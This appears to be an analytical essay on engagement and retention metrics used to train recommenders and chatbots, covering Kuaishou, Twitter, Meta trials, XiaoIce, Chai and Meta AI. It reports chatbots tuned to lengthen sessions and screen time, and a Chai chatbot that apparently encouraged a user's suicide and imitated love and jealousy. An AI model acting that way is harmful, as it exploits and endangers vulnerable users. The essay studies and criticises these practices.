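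$$r_t = \omega_c m^c_t + \omega_d m^d_t + \omega_r \frac{\beta}{v}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ and $v$ in days, the reward is 24 for a user who returns after an hour, 1 for one who returns after a day, and 0.03 for one who returns after a month. Turning a daily visitor into an hourly one therefore adds over twenty times as much reward as turning a monthly visitor into a daily one. If a system minimised the gap between visits, as RLUR does before normalisation, the monthly visitor would matter far more.

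The scrolling term has a problem similar to the Bing bug, because a shopper who scrolls past forty unsuitable coats adds more to browsing depth than one who likes the first. The researchers justify the return-time term by assuming, without testing it, that people use a system more often when they are satisfied. They trained FeedRec on logged data with the help of a simulated environment, since an immature recommender might annoy real customers. RLUR's main advance was to show an effect on live users.

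Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Recommendation for Optimizing Both Immediate Feedback and Long-term Retention*, train a recommender on both click-through rate and return frequency. They warn that a catchy title on poor content can attract clicks at first but then erode users' trust in the platform. Return frequency is meant to reveal such content, but this only works if disappointed users leave.

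Kuaishou judges SWIM, the system in its main feed, by time in the app and a seven-day retention measure. For each request, SWIM assesses about 70 possible lists of videos and shows the best one. In a week-long test in 2026, time in the app rose by 0.351% and the retention measure rose by 0.048% (confidence interval 0.01% to 0.09%). For someone who spends two hours a day on Kuaishou, the increase in time would be about 25 seconds a day. Across 400 million such users, it would be 2.8 million hours a day.

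*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes how Pinterest, where people collect images and links, ranks content by whether users will save it and come back to it. Returning to a saved item, such as a recipe, is better evidence of usefulness than reopening an app. In a two-month test with around 12 million users per group, clicks on revisited content rose by about 1%, and the number of active users rose by about 0.1%.

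Users of a job-matching site may leave because they found a job. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) found that users with too few matches were more likely to leave. It describes a slight change to the rankings to help those at risk. Fewer users left after the change, but the difference was statistically inconclusive. If more matches lead to more jobs, the change is good for users even when retention doesn't rise. Measuring retention would also require separating people who gave up from people who were hired.

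### Whether anyone asks the user

Some researchers use the word "satisfaction" for a measure made entirely of usage. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *SaFRO*, train Kuaishou's video search on a reward that is zero if the user rephrases the query, and is otherwise

$$r_{\text{sat}} = \alpha\, e^{-g/\tau} + (1-\alpha)\, R.$$

Here $g$ is the time until the user's next search, relative to what is normal for that user, $R$ is 1 if the user returns the next day and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ and $\tau$ are constants. Treating a rephrased query as a failure is reasonable. The rest of the formula is harder to defend for search, because satisfied users often stop quickly, as Zhou and colleagues themselves note. If someone finds out how to mend a tap and doesn't open the app for two weeks, that search gets almost no reward, about the same as a failed one.

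The evidence for this reward is that users who stay with the app rephrase less and search again sooner. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), from Pinterest, similarly supports a measure called Successful Sessions by showing that it correlates with weekly active users and with days active in the past two weeks. Both arguments use one usage measure to support another, which is a good way to find an early signal of retention but can't show that retained users are satisfied.

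Kuaishou also asks users directly whether they are satisfied. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", that appears under the player once someone has watched for seven seconds or half the video. Viewers can answer satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. Kuaishou shows the question on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those lead to a click, so at most one view in 10,000 gets an answer. To keep billions of watch-time records from outweighing these answers, the researchers train a small, separate part of the model on the answers and use its output to adjust the main ranking slightly.

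In week-long tests in two parts of the app, the measure of satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and the measure of dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Seven-day retention rose by about 0.04% in both, close to SWIM's gain. The tests had different baselines, so the gains aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a company need not give up retention to train on what users say. Time in the app also rose, by 0.3% to 0.4%. Li and colleagues describe the answers as judgements of the immediate experience, so they don't show whether people were glad of the extra time afterwards.

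In the tolerance study described earlier, Zou and colleagues surveyed 6,644 users and then another 3,864 about their experience more broadly. They described concrete situations, such as speeding through a video, because ready-made labels might have shaped the answers. Nearly all respondents had experienced hesitation, meaning uncertainty and extra effort before deciding whether something interested them. Many also reported tolerance, which they linked to frustration and reduced activity.

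Logs from shopping and video platforms likewise showed less activity among people with more tolerance. That supports using retention to detect wasted time, at least among users who respond to it by leaving. But the same researchers mention users who return from habit, compulsion or lack of alternatives. These users could waste just as much time and keep returning, so the rise in retention in the researchers' live test can't show whether they benefited.

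### When a pause raises engagement

To work out how often a company should interrupt its users for the sake of long-run engagement, *Learning to Suggest Breaks* applies equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. The user's rate of requests, $\lambda$, plays the predator, and their interest, $z$, which lies between 0 and 1, plays the prey. Using the platform consumes interest, and without interest the use dies away. If the platform answers a share $p$ of requests with a suggestion to take a break,

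$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt} = -\alpha\lambda + \beta z \lambda (1-p), \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = \gamma z(1-z) - \delta z \lambda(1-p).$$

In these equations $\alpha$ is how fast use fades by itself, $\beta$ is how strongly good recommendations bring the user back, $\gamma$ is how fast interest recovers, and $\delta$ is how fast consumption uses it up. In the long run, the rate of requests settles at

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\gamma}{\delta}\cdot\frac{1}{1-p}\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\cdot\frac{1}{1-p}\right),$$

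or at zero if this is negative. The rate is highest at $p^* = 1 - 2\alpha/\beta$, or at $p^* = 0$ if $\alpha/\beta$ is a half or more.

For example, let $\gamma/\delta$ be 10 requests a day and $\alpha/\beta$ be 0.25.

| Share of requests answered with a break | Interest | Requests per day | Items shown per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 8.9 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
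| 0.7 | 0.83 | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Without breaks, the user's interest is nearly exhausted. When the platform answers half of the user's requests with a break, interest doubles and the user makes a third more requests. With more breaks than that, the platform offers too little to keep the user coming back, and the user leaves when three quarters of requests are answered with a break.

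In simulations based on film ratings, personalised breaks raised engagement by 5.98%. Engagement was also 5.74% higher than under a simple rule that triggered a break once consumption passed a fixed threshold, even though the researchers chose the best threshold in hindsight. A slightly lower threshold did harm. The simulated users followed a version of the researchers' own model, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of what would happen on actual platforms.

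The model only partly aligns the platform with its users. It maximises the rate of requests, which doesn't account for sleep or anything else the user might do with the time. Users with $\alpha/\beta$ above a half get no breaks, even if they would like to use the app less, because breaks would lower their rate of requests. In these equations, breaks also always reduce the number of items shown, as the last column of the table illustrates. A company that earns money from advertisements between videos would therefore lose income from a policy that raises its engagement figure.

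The platform can also protect interest by finding content that people don't tire of. Without any breaks, halving $\delta$ in the example doubles requests from 7.5 to 15 a day and also doubles the items shown. This is much better for the company than the best break policy, but boredom may be the main thing that makes a user put the phone down.

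## Facebook and Twitter: feeds ranked by interaction

Social networks also rank posts by how people are likely to respond to them. In January 2018 Facebook announced that such responses would count for more in its News Feed, the stream of posts people see when they open the site. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that his product teams would shift their focus from helping people find "relevant content" to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018).

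Facebook said the change was for users' well-being. According to GBH (2018), Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that people can feel more connected and less lonely when they use social media to keep in touch with those they care about. Facebook would therefore give more weight to posts from friends and family, and less to posts from businesses, brands and media. Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, outlined the method in a company post, *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018). Facebook already took into account how many people reacted to, commented on or shared a post. It would now also predict which posts would start conversations, and show those higher.

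The ranking relied on predictions about single posts, but whether people feel less lonely depends on months of use. In a simple version of such a ranking, each post's score is a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities of each kind of response, much as in Kuaishou's RLUR. A comment counts as an interaction whether it is a congratulation or an insult.

In an invented example, a like has weight 1 and a comment has weight $w$. A user has a 20% chance of liking a cousin's holiday photo and a 1% chance of commenting on it. For a neighbour's post calling the new cycle lane a disgrace, the chances are 5% and 4%. If $w$ is 3, the photo scores higher, by 0.23 to 0.17. If $w$ is 10, the complaint scores higher, by 0.45 to 0.30. The order changes at $w = 5$, although the user is still more likely to like the photo. A user may be very likely to reply to the complaint even if they would rather not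 spend the evening arguing about cycle lanes.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) investigated how often this kind of ranking favours quarrels on Twitter, now called X. In April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

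The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. At the same moment, the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each one, they judged what emotions the author was expressing, reported what they felt, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other side and reported how the tweet changed their view of each side.

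The chronological feed serves as a baseline, because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking. Comparing the two feeds for the same person shows what the algorithm adds to that person's choice of accounts. The table below gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings ordinarily vary.

| Rating | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
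|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| The same, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Author's hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| The same, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The ranking raised expressed anger by about half a standard deviation but barely raised the share of tweets that users wanted. For political tweets, it matched what users wanted less well than a feed of the latest tweets did. Yet Twitter's own A/B tests, which Milli and colleagues cite, had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so the ranking would have looked like a clear success if judged by time spent.

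Milli and colleagues expected the ranked feed to make readers happier and less angry. They reasoned that platforms choose their algorithms partly by testing retention, and that good feelings bring people back. Readers did feel somewhat happier, but they also felt sadder, more anxious and a good deal angrier. This was the only one of the study's five main hypotheses that the data didn't support. The result is evidence against assuming that a company that tests for retention will end up with a pleasant product. It doesn't prove that anger brings people back, because the audit didn't follow anyone over time.

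The researchers also built a third feed from the same twenty or so tweets, keeping the ten that each user said they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. Hostility fell almost entirely because the feed had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, so the feed may have been more one-sided. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without increasing readers' exposure to their own side.

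Asking people about each tweet can show whether they wanted what they clicked on, which clicks alone can't. But participants judged every tweet, including many they would have scrolled past on the site, and some may have tired of the questions. They were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. The language model GPT-4 also rated the content of the tweets, with similar results, which makes it less likely that readers' political bias explains the findings on anger and hostility.

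The algorithm also influences the chronological feed. People follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, and authors may learn to write whatever ranks well, so the audit could understate the algorithm's long-term effect on what people see. Effects on what people believe are more doubtful. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on political polarisation within three months.

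### Paying people to use less

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested whether people use social media more than they want to. They offered people temporary payments to cut their use, and they let people set limits on their own future screen time. The 2020 experiment involved roughly 2,000 American adults aged 18 to 64 and covered six platforms, according to the researchers' later policy brief, *Digital addiction*.

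Paying people to use the apps less tests whether their use is habitual. Someone who uses these apps for 100 minutes a day might cut down to 60 while being paid, then settle at 85 after the payments end. Nobody is paying for the remaining 15-minute reduction, so it must result from having used the apps less before. If the person had gone straight back to 100, earlier use would seem to have no effect on later use. Allcott and colleagues found that the effects persisted after the payments ended, and concluded that social media are habit-forming. A log of 100 minutes every day can't provide this evidence, because it would look the same whether the person acted out of habit or made a fresh decision each morning.

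Such persistence may also occur because people learn what they enjoy. Someone who spends three weeks away from Instagram may discover that they prefer reading, and that they had used the app partly because they misjudged what they would enjoy. Under either explanation, their steady use beforehand was poor evidence of how much they wanted to use the app.

The limits test for self-control. A person who always does what they planned doesn't need to restrict themselves in advance, so an optional limit shouldn't change their use. The limits reduced use substantially in the experiment. Because participants chose the limits themselves, this result is a better answer to the revealed-preference objection than a survey in which people say they regret their screen time. However, some participants may have set limits because they thought the researchers expected it.

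Allcott and colleagues fed these results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. A much simpler model shows why such an estimate needs both parts of the experiment. Let $x_t$ be minutes of use on day $t$, and suppose that each minute today adds $h$ minutes tomorrow:

$$x_t = b + h\,x_{t-1}, \qquad \text{so that in the long run } x = \frac{b}{1-h}.$$

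With $b = 70$ and $h = 0.3$, the person settles at 100 minutes a day. If 20 of the 70 minutes in $b$ come from temptation that the person would rather resist, removing the temptation for one day cuts use by 20 minutes. Removing it permanently lowers $b$ to 50, and use settles at about 71 minutes because each day of lower use also weakens the habit. Self-control problems then account for 29% of use, not 20%. A temporary payment helps to estimate $h$, and self-set limits help to estimate the temptation.

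The 31% estimate depends on the model in the same way, so it is less certain than the finding that having limits reduced use. It could also be too low or too high for other groups, since the experiment included no one under 18 and took place in the first year of the pandemic, when people had fewer alternatives. It is also an average, so it could reflect a moderate problem for most people or a severe one for a few.

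Kuaishou's SWIM raised time in the app by 0.351%. If around 31% of time in such apps, or even half that, results from lapses of self-control, slightly more frequent lapses could account for the whole gain. The log would show the same increase if the videos had got better, so the company could not tell from that increase which had happened.

Allcott and colleagues also found evidence that people pay too little attention to how habits form and are only partly aware of their self-control problems. The two-system model assumes that users can foresee the time they will waste, so this finding makes return visits weaker evidence that they benefit.

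### Products that people use but wish did not exist

A person with perfect self-control can also use a product that makes them worse off, if everyone around them uses it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues studied this possibility in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). Economists usually measure the value of a free product by asking people how much money they would need to give it up, assuming everyone else keeps using it. But a student who leaves Instagram while the rest of the campus stays may miss invitations and jokes, so part of the payment she asks for compensates her for being left out.

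Suppose a student's well-being, measured in money, is 0 if nobody at her college uses the app, −5 if everyone does, and −30 if everyone does except her. She would have to be paid at least 25 to quit the app on her own, so the usual measure puts its benefit to her at 25. Yet she would pay up to 5 for nobody to have it. She will open the app every day because using it is her best choice given what the others are doing, not because she is confused or impulsive.

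Bursztyn and colleagues ran experiments on TikTok and Instagram with college students, who had money at stake in their answers. By the usual measure, both platforms benefited the students. Once the researchers included the harm to non-users, the estimated benefit became negative. They call this a product market trap, in which active users would prefer the product not to exist.

The trap resembles the earlier example of a user whose friends stop calling after a year of evenings online. But the student's alternatives got worse because of other people's use rather than the student's own habits, and quitting won't restore them. In both cases, retention rises because leaving has become harder.

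An ordinary A/B test can't measure this effect accurately. If Instagram gives half the students on a campus a version that is harder to do without, the other half also find that their friends are on Instagram all evening. Both groups become more dependent on it, so the difference between them understates the effect. To measure it, a company would have to assign whole campuses to each version, and would still need to ask students whether they would prefer a campus without the app.

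College students are an extreme case because so much of their social life is with people who use the same few apps. A retired photographer with followers abroad may not have this problem. Students must also imagine a campus where nobody has the app, and they may overestimate how much time people would spend together instead of moving to the next app. The finding does show that even perfect information about individual choices, including choices made calmly and in advance, can give the wrong sign for a product's value. It doesn't show that ranking by engagement created the trap, because a purely chronological Instagram could also be hard to leave on one's own.

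### Usage targets in court

Trials in 2026 made public some of the targets social media companies had set. In the first, in Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley said that she became addicted to social media as a child and that it worsened her mental health. The defendants were Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and YouTube.

Her lawyer showed the jury a 2022 document with "milestones" for Instagram, as Duffy, Delouya and Miracle report in *Takeaways* (2026). The milestones put the average time people spent there at 40 minutes for 2023, rising to 46 by 2026. Zuckerberg replied that milestones were what the company expected to see if it did good work, not goals. He said Instagram used to have goals for time spent but now focused on "utility and value".

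A milestone works as a goal only if someone changes the product to reach it. Another document is easier to interpret, because in it Mosseri, by then head of Instagram, wrote that his personal "stretch goal" was to get on track to overtake TikTok in time spent. Zuckerberg described time as a proxy for how Instagram was doing against competitors. Block and Sulkin (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg's Courtroom Reckoning* that he also acknowledged that Meta had tried in the past to keep people on the screen. They add that Mosseri once made teenagers' total time on the app a company goal.

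Other documents concerned younger children. One recorded a goal of increasing the time that 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, where the minimum age is 13, according to WSKG's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026). Zuckerberg said he didn't remember the context of an email from more than ten years ago. A 2020 document showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely as older users to keep coming back to Meta's apps, though The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) describes the comparison as between Instagram and competing apps. High retention at that age could mean that children like the product more, form habits more easily, or have all their friends there.

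YouTube had set a goal of raising viewing to more than a billion hours a day by 2016. Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering, told the jury that the site was designed to give viewers value, not to maximize viewing time, according to The Straits Times' *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value, not addiction*. He said YouTube would see endless scrolling as a failure because it meant people weren't finding what they wanted. The two aims are compatible if the extra hours come from better videos, but one person's fourth hour of viewing in a night counts toward the target as much as another person's first.

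Zuckerberg's defence was essentially the case for using retention as a metric. He called it a misconception that more time in the apps is always better for Meta's business, and asked why people would stay if they weren't having a good experience. The experiments described above suggest that they may have formed a habit, stay longer than they intended, or stay because their friends are there. Most users could still have a good experience most of the time.

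The jury found in March that negligence by both companies was a substantial factor in harming Kaley, and awarded her $6 million, including $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share was 70%. American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, as the Los Angeles Times explains in *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The judge refused a new trial in June. Meta and YouTube both appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

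The verdict concerns one person, whose difficulties Meta attributed to her childhood. The jury didn't have to decide how much of the harm came from usage targets, or how the same features affect the average user. In New Mexico, another jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties for harm to children, and in August a judge added $567 million, mostly for treating young people, according to WLRN's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). Meta said it would appeal there too.

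In August Meta agreed to pay a far larger sum, up to $18 billion, in a settlement with nearly every American state and territory, and to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers, as *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports. Of this, $5 billion depends on the states reaching similar agreements with Snap, TikTok and YouTube. The full amount would be about 30% of Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion, which is enough to affect what a company thinks is worth measuring.

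Settlements also limit what outsiders learn about these targets. Meta settled with the states a day after Mosseri testified and before Zuckerberg was due to. When Snap settled another Los Angeles case in November, two days before opening statements, Mosseri and Zuckerberg no longer had to testify in it, and the companies avoided the release of more internal documents, according to The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026).

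## Chai: a chatbot trained to prolong conversations

Designers of companion chatbots set similar targets before large language models made such products common. Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in 2014 as a companion with whom people could form lasting emotional ties. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that the chatbot had attracted 660 million active users by July 2018. Developers can measure a ticket-booking bot by how often it books a ticket, but a companion has no comparable success rate, so Microsoft's team tracked the number of active users and the average number of conversation turns per session.

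XiaoIce's developers used trial and error to raise the number of turns per conversation, from 5 in the first version to 23 in the fourth, released in 2016. Conversations with digital assistants lasted between 1 and 3 turns, and conversations between people averaged 9 in the team's own study. More turns don't necessarily make a conversation better, since two friends might stop after nine because they are going to the cinema.

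A chatbot can prolong a conversation just by asking "what do you mean?", because the user then has to explain. Zhou and colleagues argue that their measure mostly avoids this problem because they average it over millions of users and one to six months, and few people go back to a chatbot that bores them. But bored users who leave drop out of the average, as Ben did in the earlier worked example, so the loss shows up only in the count of active users. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) reports that other information systems use sessions per user as the long-term signal, as Bing did, and turns per session only as a short-term one.

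The longest text conversation with XiaoIce ran to 7,151 turns over 29 and a half hours. An earlier paper, *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), treats such sessions as evidence of the chatbot's value in people's daily lives. Zhou and colleagues, who were more worried, set a 30-minute timeout to force breaks for users' health and acknowledged that people might become addicted or isolate themselves by talking only to XiaoIce. Their main example is a user who, after about nine weeks, came to prefer XiaoIce whenever he needed someone to talk to. They present this as a success, and it may have been, but nobody could tell from the conversation log whether he had stopped talking to other people.

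### Turning conversations into labels

Chai went further than Microsoft by using a prediction of continued conversation to choose each reply. Irvine and colleagues started with GPT-J, an openly available language model with 6 billion parameters, and trained it further on novels, because ordinary dialogue data had made its replies bland. They then labelled replies in Chai's logs automatically, in three ways:

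- Under the continuation label, a reply is good if the user sends at least $K$ more messages after it. The researchers tried several values of $K$, and 2 worked best.
- Under the retry label, a reply is good unless the user presses a button to get a different one.
- Under the combined label, a reply is good only if it passes both tests.

Suppose a user reads five replies from a detective character, asks for a new version of the second, and stops after the fifth. With $K = 2$, the labels are as follows.

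| Reply | User messages after it | Continuation | Retry | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | good | good | good |
| 2 | 3 | good | bad | bad |
| 3 | 2 | good | good | good |
| 4 | 1 | bad | good | bad |
| 5 | 0 | bad | good | bad |

A user may stop for reasons unrelated to the chatbot's reply, such as dinner being ready. These interruptions can follow any kind of reply, so they mostly average out over millions of conversations. But the continuation label is biased against replies that suit the end of a conversation. "Sleep well" nearly always comes near the end, so the label marks it as bad even if the user welcomed it. The retry label doesn't have this problem, because someone who is happy with a goodnight message has no reason to ask for another.

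A small reward model, in most tests a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, learns to predict these labels from the recent conversation. When a user writes, the chatbot generates four candidate replies, the reward model scores them, and the app sends the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-N sampling, does not change the chatbot's parameters, so the chatbot could have produced any of the chosen replies without the reward model.

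Generating 16 candidates instead of 4 lengthened conversations by another 13.6%, but it takes four times as much computing and can slow the app down. An artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%, and a delay of two seconds by 6%, even though the replies were no worse. Training on ten times as many examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making the reward model ten times larger added 5 points. The greater benefit from data favours companies that already have logs of many users' conversations.

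### The 30-day test

Irvine and colleagues then compared the three labels over thirty days. They gave separate groups of new users the same chatbot with one of the three reward models or none. The table shows the changes relative to the group with no reward model.

| Label the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Retry rate | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% ± 4.4 |
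| No retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% ± 4.5 |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% ± 4.5 |

These are relative changes. If 10 in 100 users would normally be active on day 30, a rise of 30.3% means about 13 are. The researchers give no error margins for conversation length in this test, but the margins in their other tests were about 1 to 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 3.6% and 23.6%.

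The retention figures are less precise. If their errors are independent, the margin of error on the difference between any two is a little over 6 points. The retry model's lead of 12.6 points over the continuation model is about twice that, so it is probably real. The combined model's lead of 5.6 points over the retry model is within the margin, so the test doesn't show that also rewarding longer conversations improved retention.

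The researchers ran the test to see whether avoiding retries could improve retention separately from conversation length, but they did not investigate why it did. One possible reason is that users who keep writing may be enjoying themselves, or they may be correcting a chatbot that has forgotten their character's name. Pressing retry is a more specific sign of dissatisfaction with a reply, and someone who puts up with poor replies for one evening may not open the app again. The continuation model may also have favoured replies that leave something unresolved over replies that end a conversation well, which would lengthen the session without making users more likely to come back.

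Averaging could also explain part of the gap. Keeping more light users raises retention but lowers the average length, the reverse of what happened when Ben left. Fewer retries overall can't explain it, since the retry rate fell by about the same amount in all three groups, and fell most with the continuation model.

Chai's usual way of choosing reward models would have missed the retry model's advantage. The team first tested each new model on conversation length for about twelve hours, and went on to a 30-day retention test only if it beat the previous best. A model that raised length by 3.6% would not have qualified. Models trained on star ratings, the nearest Chai came to asking users what they thought, did poorly on length too. Predicting four-star ratings raised it by 1.2%, with a margin of 2.5 points, and the paper includes no retention results for these models. (Ratings also gave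 the reward model little to learn from, because 84% of them had the full four stars.)

According to the paper's abstract, increasing conversation length by up to 70% translates into a rise in retention of more than 30%. In the 30-day test, however, the version with the longest conversations had the smallest gain in retention.

The length figures also leave out the longest conversations. On one day in October 2022, half of Chai's 531,044 conversations had ten messages or fewer, but more than 6,000 had over 500. With so many extreme values, the average would not stabilize however many conversations the team collected, so they counted only those of up to 100 messages. The cutoff is a reasonable statistical fix, but it excludes the conversations where signs of dependence seem most likely. Extending a conversation from 90 messages to 110 would also remove it from the average and so lower the measured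 length.

### Captivation and entertainment

Irvine and colleagues base the study on what they call a simple assumption, that users who find the replies captivating will probably talk for longer and be more likely to return. Using length and retention to measure quality requires the converse, that people who talk for longer and return do so because they are captivated. That may not be true of users like the widower.

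The researchers did not measure users' well-being or dependence, or ask them later whether they were glad they had spent the time. They also did not check whether the chatbots' statements were true.

Chai's best defence is that it sells entertainment. Irvine and colleagues say plainly that they want to keep users in engrossing, enjoyable conversations. Crime novelists aren't expected to show that their books do more than entertain, and factual accuracy hardly matters when the user is talking to a fictional pirate. If the purpose is pleasure, each enjoyable hour is a benefit, and usage is decent evidence of it. The retry label fits this defence especially well because retrying lets users replace a dull scene with a better one.

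This defence is weaker for the friends and mentors that Chai also offers. Someone who asks a mentor whether to leave a job needs good advice, but the continuation label records only whether they wrote back. Chai also picks each line by predicting whether this user will continue, whereas a novel's text doesn't change in response to its reader. Chai uses the same reward for the pirate and the mentor, so a rise in the average could come from better stories, worse advice that needs more follow-up questions, or both.

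### Longer sessions after 2023

In its timeline of product updates, Chai says it released the best-of-four reward model in March 2023 and credits the model with a huge boost to day-30 retention. Two months later, Chai began to change the chatbot itself with proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method, with the stated purpose to "decrease the probability a chat session ends". In June 2023, it added a larger reward model, trained on 100 million signals to reduce retries and lengthen sessions.

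Chai reports that later training methods raised engagement by 20% in 2024 and 15% in 2025. In November 2025 it began training much larger models to increase revenue and screen time, and it says both rose by 25% after the release in December. These are the company's own figures and, unlike the 2023 paper's results, they come without error margins or group sizes, so they are better evidence of Chai's aims than of how much each change achieved.

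Chai's researchers did have doubts about retention. In *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), they write that it may not match the metrics of true interest perfectly. Their alternative was the average time spent per visiting user, on the grounds that good conversations keep people captivated for longer. They estimate it from the share of a group of users who are active around time $t$, and find that this declines roughly as

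$$E^*(t) = \alpha t^{\gamma},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the initial level of use and $\gamma$, which is negative, sets how quickly use fades. For illustration, if $\gamma$ is −0.5, use on day 30 is 18% of what it was on day 1. If a new chatbot changes $\gamma$ to −0.4, the figure is 26%. This describes a whole month better than a single retention figure does, but it is still a measure of usage.

### Reported harm and Chai's response

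In 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man had died by suicide after talking for six weeks to a Chai chatbot called Eliza. According to Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023), his widow's statements and the chat logs she supplied indicated that the chatbot had encouraged him to kill himself. It had also told him that his wife and children were dead and written messages imitating love and jealousy. His widow said he would still be alive without the chatbot. A researcher at KU Leuven said the man had developed an extremely strong emotional dependence on it.

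The reports don't establish how much the chatbot contributed to his death, or what part Chai's choice of reward played. The man had become anxious about the climate and isolated from family and friends before he turned to the app. It is also unclear whether a reward model selected the replies he received. A chatbot trained on novels could well produce declarations of love even if it were never rewarded for long conversations.

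One of Chai's co-founders told Vice that "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work, and neither co-founder blamed the underlying model, which another organisation had developed. The other co-founder, William Beauchamp, said the team had worked around the clock after hearing of the death to add a feature that displays helpful text when a conversation turns to something unsafe. When Vice's reporters tested the app, it still gave them harmful information about suicide.

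That April, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) reported in *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* that some moderation can raise retention, though heavy-handed moderation seemed to make the app less enjoyable. This gives a company a commercial reason to moderate, but only until moderation starts to drive users away. A safeguard that protects a few vulnerable people but mildly annoys everyone else would look like a mistake if judged by retention.

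In June, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) set out further measures in *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework*. Before releasing a new character, Chai runs thousands of logged conversations through it, and rejects the character if an automatic classifier finds its replies unsafe. The company also stores all conversations so that staff can review any that users report. To measure progress, the researchers calculate the share of words in users' conversations that appear on a list covering hate speech, self-harm, sexual content and violence. They report that this share fell after major updates, the latest in March 2023.

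Counting listed words misses much of what made the Belgian conversations alarming. Eliza's message "We will live together, as one person, in paradise" probably contains none of them. A reply that directs someone to a suicide hotline probably does, so it would make the app look less safe.

By July 2026 Apple was reviewing a new version of the app, which Beauchamp believed to be the safest so far. In a company press release, *Conversation with CHAI AI* (PR Newswire, 2026), he described a new safety system that staff test by trying to get around it. He said the company wanted to delight its customers and protect their long-term well-being. The release also describes Chai as designed to be "the most engaging social AI". It includes a revenue figure of more than $100 million a year but no data on users' well-being.

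## Meta: reactions and usage as signals for chatbots

Chai rewarded its chatbot when users kept writing. Meta instead trained its general assistant, Meta AI, to earn more hearts, which users can leave by pressing on a reply. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this training.

Han and colleagues argue that the annotators whose judgements usually guide such training may not want what ordinary users want. Hearts come from users themselves, though on only about 0.1% of replies. The researchers chose hearts because Meta AI has enough traffic to collect many of them, a heart is clearly positive, and people who leave hearts are more likely to come back. They don't claim that hearts measure satisfaction directly, and admit that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes".

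### Hearts and the second week

To compare possible signals, the researchers related what new users did on their first day to whether they were active between days 8 and 14. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome change with each factor. This let them control for other first-day differences, such as how many prompts a person sent and how often they generated images.

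| Share of first-day replies that received | Odds ratio for a rise of 10 percentage points |
|---|---|
| A heart | 1.08 |
| A thumbs-up | 1.05 |
| A thumbs-down | 0.93 |

The odds of something with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$. If 20% of new users normally return in the second week, the odds of returning are 0.25. For similar users whose share of hearts is 10 percentage points higher, the odds are 1.08 times as high, or 0.27, so about 21.3% return. If the share of thumbs-down is 10 percentage points higher instead, 18.9% return.

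Ten percentage points is an enormous change when the average is 0.1%. The version that Meta trained hardest for hearts raised the average to 0.128%. Even if hearts caused people to return, this would multiply the odds by only

$$1.08^{\,0.028/10} \approx 1.0002,$$

so three or four more people in 100,000 would come back.

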